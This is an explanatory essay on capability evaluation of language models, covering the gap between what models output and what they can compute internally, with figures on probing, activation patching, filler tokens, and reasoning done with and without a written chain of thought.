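# When a model can compute internally what it cannot do from its inputs, and what that means for capability evaluation

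## How a model can fail a task it has the internal means to do

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, usually as text and sometimes as images or sound, and scores the answers. Some evaluations measure how useful a model is. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, test whether it could give serious help with harmful activities such as building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

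A score measures how a model answered the inputs it received and, less directly, which computations it can carry out. In some experiments, a model fails a task posed in words or pictures but completes it when researchers write the same information directly into its internal state. The difference between those two results is the input-route gap. Most of the direct evidence for it comes from small open-weight models and toy systems built for the purpose. It is uncertain how much of this evidence carries over to the largest commercial models.

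### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. As *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".) It then assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

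Each layer updates a hidden state by addition. In the scheme that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the update has this form:

new state = old state + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information only from the hidden states of the same token and earlier tokens. The feed-forward term then transforms the token's updated hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. To write a longer answer, it appends that token to the text and runs again.

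A vision-language model is a language model with a vision encoder attached, so images enter it by a different route than text. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examines PaliGemma-3B, a small model whose encoder turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patch tokens. An adapter converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for text, and the same 18 layers then process words and patches together.

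A model's work on a task has three rough stages. Encoding turns the input into hidden states that carry the needed information. In computation, the layers work on that information, for example by adding two numbers or linking two facts. Readout turns the result into an output. These stages can overlap, because the layers that finish recognising a picture may already be working on the question about it.

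Anyone with a model's weights can record and change its hidden states during a run. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded hidden states to test whether they encode a given fact. Activation patching, or injection, changes a hidden state during a run, usually by replacing it with one from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Overwriting one hidden state with its counterpart from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the completion to "Paris". A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states to shift the model's behaviour. A common way to compute one, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other.

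### Where a wrong answer can come from

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. They presented each problem both as typed text and as a picture of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solved 94% of the typed problems and 31% of the pictured ones.

The model's failure on the photographed question is mostly a failure of computation rather than of encoding, which would mean it could not read the picture. Sun and colleagues asked the model only to transcribe the image, then gave it its own transcript as a typed question, and accuracy rose to 95%. When answering pictured questions directly, most of the models gave outputs 8.6 to 85 times shorter than for typed ones and skipped the step-by-step calculation. Written reasoning of this kind, called a chain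 of thought, gives a model extra passes through its layers before it produces an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed no drop in accuracy, scoring 96% on typed problems and 97% on pictured ones.

Real encoding failures do occur. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared matching tasks in images and text, such as counting objects in an image and counting words in a text. The hidden states of the image came to resemble those of the text only in the later layers. At each layer, a token can attend to other tokens only through their states from the layer below, so information that forms in late layers reaches the answer with few layers left to use it. Copying the late image states back into earlier layers, a technique called back-patching, closed about a third of the performance gap between the formats on average. Shanbhag and colleagues found a compatible pattern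 in PaliGemma-3B, where attention to the image stayed low until the final layers.

A model can fail to add two numbers even when it represents both internally. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models on sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When the models answered wrongly, both numbers could be decoded from their hidden states, but the total could not.

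Readout can fail as well. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to identify correct answers from the hidden states. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

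An evaluator who looks only at outputs sees the same thing in all of these cases, namely a wrong answer.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Fluent speakers make false starts and lose track of long sentences because their memory and attention are limited, and we don't conclude from these errors that they lack the grammar.

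The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, citing studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys with no apparent regard for gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which an unsupported object floats, as if surprised. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made the case for a real inability much stronger. Among the constraints that could mislead a comparison with machines, Firestone lists that they "accept sensory input differently", which is the constraint at issue in an input-route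 gap.

Talk of what a model "knows" invites objections. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour matches that standard. They complain that researchers on language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction: a good score, people readily say, may not reflect real ability, while a bad score passes as proof of inability. They describe several things that can mask an ability:

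- The test may demand something extra. A model can give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", and still do badly when a prompt asks it to name the better sentence by number.
- The model may have too little computation available. An experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times, got a common-sense question about glow sticks and jars wrong after a few repetitions and right after more.
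- Another process may interfere. Small transformers that have learned a general method for modular addition can go on giving wrong answers until training clears out the answers they had memorised earlier.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as settled that failing a single test does not prove that a model lacks a capacity, nor does passing one prove that it has it.

"Ideal conditions" is a loose standard, because someone determined to credit a model with an ability can always name one more constraint that might have got in the way. The narrower idea of latent competence leaves less room for this. A model has latent competence at a task if it can carry out the computation once the needed information is in its hidden states in usable form. An experimenter can test this by putting the information there and seeing whether the model completes the task. Park, Okawa and colleagues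 (2024) ran a similar test in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with toy image generators, which responded to internal changes earlier in training than to prompts.

### What a low score shows

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance. It can involve better prompts, worked examples, tools, room for a chain of thought, extra training, or changes to the model's internals.

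The better the elicitation, the more strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the ability. Let q be the probability that the evaluator's methods would bring out the ability if the model had it. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails with probability 1 − q. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 1/(1 − q). If q is 0.2, the factor is 1.25, and an evaluator who started at even odds should become about 56% confident that the model lacks the ability. If q is 0.95, the factor is 20 and the confidence rises to about 95%. Nim's failure is informative because his teachers had already removed the most plausible other reason for it.

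In practice nobody knows q. Knowing what the evaluator tried would help, but papers often don't report it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in *Frontier Lag*. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. They write that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

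Sun and colleagues' results on GSM8K show how much a model's score can depend on configuration. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved by five of their seven models.

| Model | All typed | Instruction typed, problem as image | All as image | Image, transcribe and solve in one pass | Image, transcribe, then solve from transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 85 | 97 | 78 | 68 |
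| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95 | 4 | 95 | 66 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94 | 40 | 31 | 57 | 95 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78 | 50 | 43 | 74 | 88 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 76 | 55 |

Pixtral-12B solved three quarters of the school mathematics problems when it was given them as pictures and told to copy out the text first. An evaluator who gave it the problems only as typed text would have reported that it cannot do school mathematics. No format was best for every model. Two-step transcription greatly improved Qwen3-VL-8B's results but lowered GPT-5.2's score by almost 30 points.

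### The input-route gap

The input-route gap compares the best result through ordinary inputs with the best result through injection, on the same items. Let X be the set of inputs the evaluator allows: wordings, formats, examples, instructions to reason at length. Let J be the set of injections the evaluator allows, each one fixing which hidden states to change, at which layer, and where the replacement values come from. Write A for accuracy. Then

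G = (max of A(j) over all j in J) − (max of A(x) over all x in X)

G is undefined until someone specifies both sets. Suppose, for illustration, that some injection brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 90% on GSM8K. If X contains only the plain picture of the problem, G is about 59 points. If X also contains typed text, G is about −4 points, and there is no hidden ability to explain. Each figure is correct for its X. The larger one might matter to a company whose product receives only camera images, but an evaluator asking what a determined user could get the model to do should use the smaller one.

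Adding inputs to X can only lower G or leave it unchanged, and adding injections to J can only raise it or leave it unchanged. So a researcher can produce a large gap by searching hundreds of injections but trying only one prompt. Even a single label such as "as an image" covers many inputs. Changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 38 points in Sun and colleagues' tests, where handwriting did worst, and *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that large or standard fonts nearly closed the gap between pictured and typed text. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the best input and injection on one group of items and measure G on another.

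A further condition on J is that an injection may use only information that the input also contains. The Eiffel Tower patch breaks this rule because "Paris" came from the other prompt, and nothing about the Colosseum could have supplied it. That patch is good evidence about where the model stores a landmark's location, but it would be no evidence of a hidden ability. Back-patching follows the rule because it copies states from the model's own run on the same image. But following the rule is not enough to show that the ability was the model's own. The question "17 × 23" determines its answer, so a vector encoding 391 strictly adds no information, but whoever built the vector has done the multiplication.

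G is easy to confuse with what researchers on vision-language models call the modality gap, which compares a model's scores on two ordinary inputs. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU and replaced some of the words with pictures of the things they name. It tested 42 models, including commercial ones that most small-scale work on hidden states cannot reach. Every model scored lower with the pictures, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. *TokenSwap* kept only questions that a separate model had answered correctly as text, which may tilt the comparison towards text. Both scores belong to X. An evaluator who can type the question would use the higher one, and G depends on whether any injection beats it.

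### The readout gap

The readout gap is the difference between what someone can decode from a model's hidden states and what the model outputs. Gekhman and colleagues define it for factual questions. They collect correct and incorrect candidate answers, and measure knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods may use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method beats the best external method by a clear margin. The comparison is similar to G, with the added requirement of using the best external method. Across their three models, the internal score was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms, though the figure was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. However, the internal method was a probe trained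 on about 2,000 labelled questions, and the external methods had no such training. Those questions concerned other facts, so the probe could not have memorised the answers, but it may have picked up general signs of a plausible answer.

In a readout gap, the information arrives through an ordinary input, and an outside classifier finds it in the model's hidden states. In an input-route gap, the experimenter changes how the information arrives, and the model itself must produce the answer. Either gap can occur without the other. If a vision encoder loses a minus sign, no probe on the later hidden states will recover it, so there is no readout gap, but injecting the sign might let the model solve the equation. Conversely, a model may hold a fact that a probe can read but fail to output it under every input and injection anyone has tried.

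Much of the literature uses the word "competence" without separating having information from being able to use it for a task. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses "competence" for what researchers decode from inside the model. Under either definition, evidence that a model contains information can be mistaken for evidence that it could do the task. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a case where the difference mattered. The model's internal representations of hazards were nearly perfect, but interventions on its hidden states still failed to correct its errors.

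## Trying other ways of presenting the task before looking inside the model

To calculate the input-route gap, an evaluator needs the best score the model can reach through ordinary inputs, so finding that score comes before changing any hidden state. It is also easier, because anyone who can send questions to a model can reword them, even without access to its weights.

### Finding the best input

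A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write every item in one master form and produce all other versions from it by a fixed rule, so that no version contains a fact that another lacks.
2. Test the parts of the task separately. If the question is who married the performer of "Imagine", also ask who performed "Imagine" and who married John Lennon. A model that fails one of these may simply not know the fact.
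3. Divide the items at random into a development set and a held-out set.
4. On the development set, vary the format, the modality (text, image or sound), the language, the order of the material, the number of times the question appears, the number of worked examples before it and the room for written reasoning.
5. Run the best version once on the held-out items, run the original version on the same items, and report both scores.

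The held-out set keeps lucky prompt choices from inflating the reported score. Suppose that 17 versions of a prompt all have a true accuracy of 50%, and an evaluator tries each on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 17 scores will be about 56% on average, although that version is no better than the rest. In practice the versions share items, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but only testing on fresh items removes it.

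A worse mistake is to count an item as solved if any version solves it. By that rule, a model that guessed at random among five options would solve 98% of the items in 17 independent tries. The rule is fair when a user can easily check the answers, as with code that either runs or crashes, because trying many prompts is then a real way to get the answer.

Versions of a task that contain the same information can still differ in how much they help the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series that trains models from scratch to compare designs, tested how well models of up to 8 billion parameters could find a person's birth year in a text padded with unrelated Wikipedia passages. Models with a substitute for ordinary attention that uses less compute never got above 73.3% with 2,000 tokens of padding. But two of them scored 100% in texts of 8,000 tokens when the sentence to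 find was an odd one announcing a "special magic number". Unlike a birth year, that sentence stands out from its surroundings, so the magic-number score is a misleading measure of whether these models can find facts in ordinary documents.

When all the items are in one language, evaluators can easily forget to try another. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared 11 languages by cutting off models' written reasoning partway and checking whether the right answer had already emerged. Signs of this unwritten reasoning were strong in languages with plenty of training text and weaker in those with little. An evaluator with items in a less common language should therefore run them in English too.

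### Text and images

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, and researchers have often attributed models' failures on them to poor reasoning.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that the models mostly fail to perceive the grids correctly. They had a vision-language model describe each image separately in words, then gave it the descriptions along with the images and asked for the solution. The descriptions could not reveal the rule, because finding it requires comparing images.

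On Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On Bongard-LOGO, where the solver must find the concept that one group of drawings shares and another lacks, the score rose from 62% to 73%. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up, the older model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22% to 34.5%. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the pair scored 82.5%, not far below GPT-4o's 93% alone.

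Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest mistake in it. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o failed 44 without descriptions, and 39 of those failures began with a misread image. With descriptions, it failed 37, and 24 of those began with a misread image. Failures of reasoning rose from 5 to 13. Counting only the earliest mistake hides any later ones, so GPT-4o probably could not have solved some of the puzzles it misread even from a perfect description.

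Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better perception, but part of it could come from the extra text a model has to compute over when it writes descriptions first. A control in which the model wrote equally long but less useful text would have helped to separate the two. The models tested are also old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same family, so these particular failures are no guide to current frontier models. Splitting perception from reasoning still works on any puzzle that a model gets wrong.

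Text is not always the better choice, though this result and the earlier ones on typed and pictured questions might suggest it is. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) introduces a task on which Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with a picture than with text. A short program draws rectangles and trapeziums as separate lines, with exact coordinates and in shuffled order. The model must count each kind of shape, either from the program or from the picture it produces. Worked examples and written reasoning helped the models count the total number of shapes from the code, but did not much help them tell the two kinds apart.

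Singh and colleagues were looking for models that do better with pictures, and they dropped LLaVA from most of the study because it scored 6% on the pictures and 7% on the code. Their result shows that models do better with pictures on some tasks, but not that such tasks are common. They also cite work on geometry problems in which Qwen3 models did best with text alone.

The program determines every pixel of the picture, but the software that drew it has already joined the scattered lines into closed shapes, which is part of the work of counting them. If the evaluator lets the model run code and look at the result, the model can make this conversion itself, and its score with the picture fairly measures what it can do. Without such a tool, the drawing software has done part of the task for the model.

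### With and without written reasoning

Room to write can help most on questions that need several facts in sequence. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first find John Lennon and then use him to find Yoko Ono. The layers run in one direction, so if the model arrives at "John Lennon" in layer 20 but stores the fact about his marriage in layer 10, it can no longer look that fact up. Once the model writes the name down, the name enters again at the first layer as a token, and the second lookup becomes a one-fact question.

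How far can models get without writing? Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, assembled questions that they had to answer immediately. One with two hops asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives these results for the best prompts he tried:

- Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions.
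- Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.
- GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% and 3.9%.

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model might treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others. Users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered its score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would have raised its score. The choice of facts also affected the results. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions,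 while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without reasoning through both hops. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may correctly answer the United States just because her name often appears near that country's in its training data, without using any facts about the Olympics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

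For tighter control, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, recalled the individual facts and combined them well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they performed at chance, even though their training had included hundreds of worked examples of such questions. Llama 3 8B did no better when it was forced to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second.

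This failure depended on which facts the model had to combine. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, for instance that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on what it already knew about Scala for the second. The model answered about 20% of two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. It knew the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, so a model that always combined what it knew would have scored roughly 65%. Llama 3 8B scored less than a third of that, but it could not have reached 20% through memory or shortcuts. It also scored above zero when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. An evaluator who had run only the first experiment would have reported that these models cannot combine facts internally.

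Model size makes a large difference when all the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall them from training. *Physics of Language Models* gave its models three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, then asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining one of each. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The smaller models still failed with other wordings and answer formats, although each could find a single stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

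Larger models don't have this trouble. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with the facts for each hop and repeated both the problem and the tables. It correctly answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 lookup questions, with chains of up to ten hops. The instructions were to give the answer as the first token, and OpenAI's service recorded no hidden reasoning.

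Under the same conditions, Astra solved 92% of the puzzles from the original ARC benchmark, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen, a related number puzzle. Small models' failures on chains of lookups are therefore weak evidence about frontier models, whose silent computation is now much more capable but still has substantial limits.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models do better when meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, are placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt's headline figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that included the numbers. Adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three hops. Opus 4's score on two hops rose from 17% to 31%.

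One of his test questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 always got it wrong.

General-purpose models have not always been able to use filler. Brauer and colleagues recount that Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots, and that Pfau and colleagues (2024) found one only in small transformers they had trained to use filler. In Brauer and colleagues' own tests, filler raised the open model DeepSeek V3's score on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points on sums of two recalled facts.

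Filler placed before the question did not help in these tests. Tokens attend only backwards, so the states of filler tokens cannot contain work on a question that follows them. Order can matter for the same reason when a prompt contains a long document. If the question comes last, it cannot affect how the model processes the document.

Filler helps a model less than written reasoning does. The state of a filler token in layer 20 can influence the answer only through layer 21 and above, so more filler lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. Written reasoning does add them, because each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer. Brauer and colleagues found that the hidden states over the filler looked more like the model's usual single pass spread across more positions than like a written derivation.

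The benefit also varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and multiplications of four-digit numbers. The models saw ten worked examples and had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

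| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

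Claude Opus 4.6 showed the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. However, its interface does not let a user write filler directly into the model's answer, which may have biased which responses were counted. The same applies to GPT-5.2.

The kind of filler also matters, and the best kind depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B, including digits of pi, animal names and random numbers. The kinds that most harmed multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples gave the best results when it had five or ten, and vice versa. An evaluator who chose the filler first and added examples afterwards would have ended up with one of the worst combinations. Evaluators therefore need to vary these settings together on the development set.

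Filler can also lower scores. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to near zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of keeping to the short answer format. The score alone would look like a lost ability, but reading a few dozen raw outputs would reveal the cause. For GPT-6 Astra, 500 filler tokens raised the score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points, but just 10 lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

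Repeating the question is as simple as adding filler and can work as well. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled facts without worked examples, five repeats of the question raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%. Adding ten worked examples to the same repeats raised the score only to 85.7%, so the examples helped little once the question was repeated. Greenblatt does not know why repetition helps. Part of the reason may be that tokens in a later copy, unlike those in the first, can attend to the complete question.

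### What a difference between versions shows

If a model fails one version of a task but succeeds at another, and neither luck nor memory could explain the success, then it can compute the answer from the second input. This refutes a report that the model cannot do the task. It doesn't show that the model can use the same computation when given the first version, and there is often reason to doubt that it can.

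In the shape task, a slanted side is easy to see in the picture, but the model has to work it out from coordinates in the code, so the two versions may require different computations. Singh and colleagues also compared the vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from, and found that learning to handle pictures had brought essentially no improvement on the code version. They raised the score on that version by training the model to produce, from the code, the hidden states it would have had from the picture. Before that training, the model could already use such states but did not produce them when given the code.

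Written reasoning raises the same difficulty. If a model writes that Russ's spouse is Hay and then names the city where Hay was born, it has answered two easy questions one after the other. This shows that it has both facts and can use each, but not that it can link them in a single pass.

Filler adds no information and no written steps, but a gain from it does not by itself show that the model used the filler tokens for computation. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the filler tokens' hidden states. But Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication without worked examples when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. Those tokens could not have been processing the question. They may have helped by shifting positions or by changing how the model distributed its attention.

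None of this matters much if the only aim is to learn what a user could get out of the model. When a permitted prompt does as well as the best injection, the input-route gap is zero and the original failure was ordinary under-elicitation. On the Euler question, for example, Gemini 3 Pro failed four times out of five without filler, and the remedy was to add some numbers to the prompt. This mundane explanation doesn't make the ability any less dangerous, since a user can add the numbers too.

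When the model may write out its steps, it answers Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented facts well, so there is no failure to explain. Without visible reasoning, it fails to combine the two facts even though it demonstrably knows both. That makes these questions good candidates for back-patching if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do without writing out its steps.

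## Probing for information the model holds but does not use

Rewording a task shows whether some input brings out the right answer, but not whether the model failed at encoding, computation or readout when it got another version wrong. Anyone with the model's weights can use linear probes to tell these failures apart. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

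### How to run a probe

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) tests whether models represent what kind of help a request calls for before they begin to answer. It sorts requests by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. For a request to set an alarm for 17:15, the answers are no, no and yes.

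For each request, they recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, before the model had produced any output. That token can attend to the whole request. For each question and each layer, they then fitted a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state and p is the estimated probability of a "yes". Fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged. Choo and colleagues used 1,600 requests for fitting, another 160 to pick the best layer for each question, and a further 920 for the final test. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layers were 14, 7 and 16.

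The best score among probes on 32 layers is partly due to luck, so the layer has to be chosen on data separate from the test set, as a prompt does. Closely related items also have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe can succeed on a test item that is nearly identical to a training item.

Finally, the model answers the same test items, and the evaluator scores its answers by the same measure as the probe's. Choo and colleagues gave each model the definitions and four worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave all three labels correctly for 68.0% of the requests, and the probes for 94.0%. The evaluator learns more by comparing results item by item than from the two averages. The probes alone were right on 29.6% of requests, the model's answer alone on 3.6%, both on 64.4%, and neither on 2.4%. Across four open models, the probes scored 25 to 38 points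 higher than the models' answers.

Much of that lead has little to do with hidden states, because the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the model had seen only four. After the same training, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs in the requests, without using the model, scored 83.3%. A stronger version that also used short strings of characters scored 86.0%. On ordinary requests, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B therefore added about 8 points to what the text alone would give.

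The probes had a larger advantage over text-only classifiers on a separate set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these requests stated how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, and then asked for that number. The title makes the request look as if it needs a live lookup, but the request already contains the answer. On this set, the probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the best text-only classifier.

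### Comparing numbers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two numbers is larger when only one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Given one worked example, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two of them, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named the second number, whatever the values. Probes on the last prompt token were correct 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

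Yuchi and colleagues then trained the models on the task in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The second added the probe's error to the training loss, which pushed the hidden states to encode the comparison more clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

| Model | Answers, untrained | Probe, untrained model | Answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Answers, fine-tuning with probe error |
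|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The second method raised the average from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. This is some evidence that a better internal representation leads to better answers, but ordinary fine-tuning helped far more. Fine-tuned models are also the fairer comparison for the probes, because both learned from labelled examples. The probes led the models without fine-tuning by 39 points on average, and the fine-tuned ones by about 5.

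These models also show that a large readout gap can exist without any input-route gap. All of them compared two numbers correctly every time when both were in the same notation. A user can therefore get the right answer by writing 570 instead of 5.7 × 10², and no injection can improve on that 100% accuracy.

### The model's own output scores

Comparing a probe only with the word a model outputs ignores the scores the model gave to each possible token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that these scores can contain most of the supposedly hidden information.

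Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did not, each because of a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. To compare it with a probe, Villuri and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.964, but the model's own YES score minus its NO score reached 0.887 without any training. This difference was always positive, which is why the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions.

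Moving the cut-off for the output scores from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, because it shifted the scores so that the old cut-off fell in the middle of them. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about 0.01.

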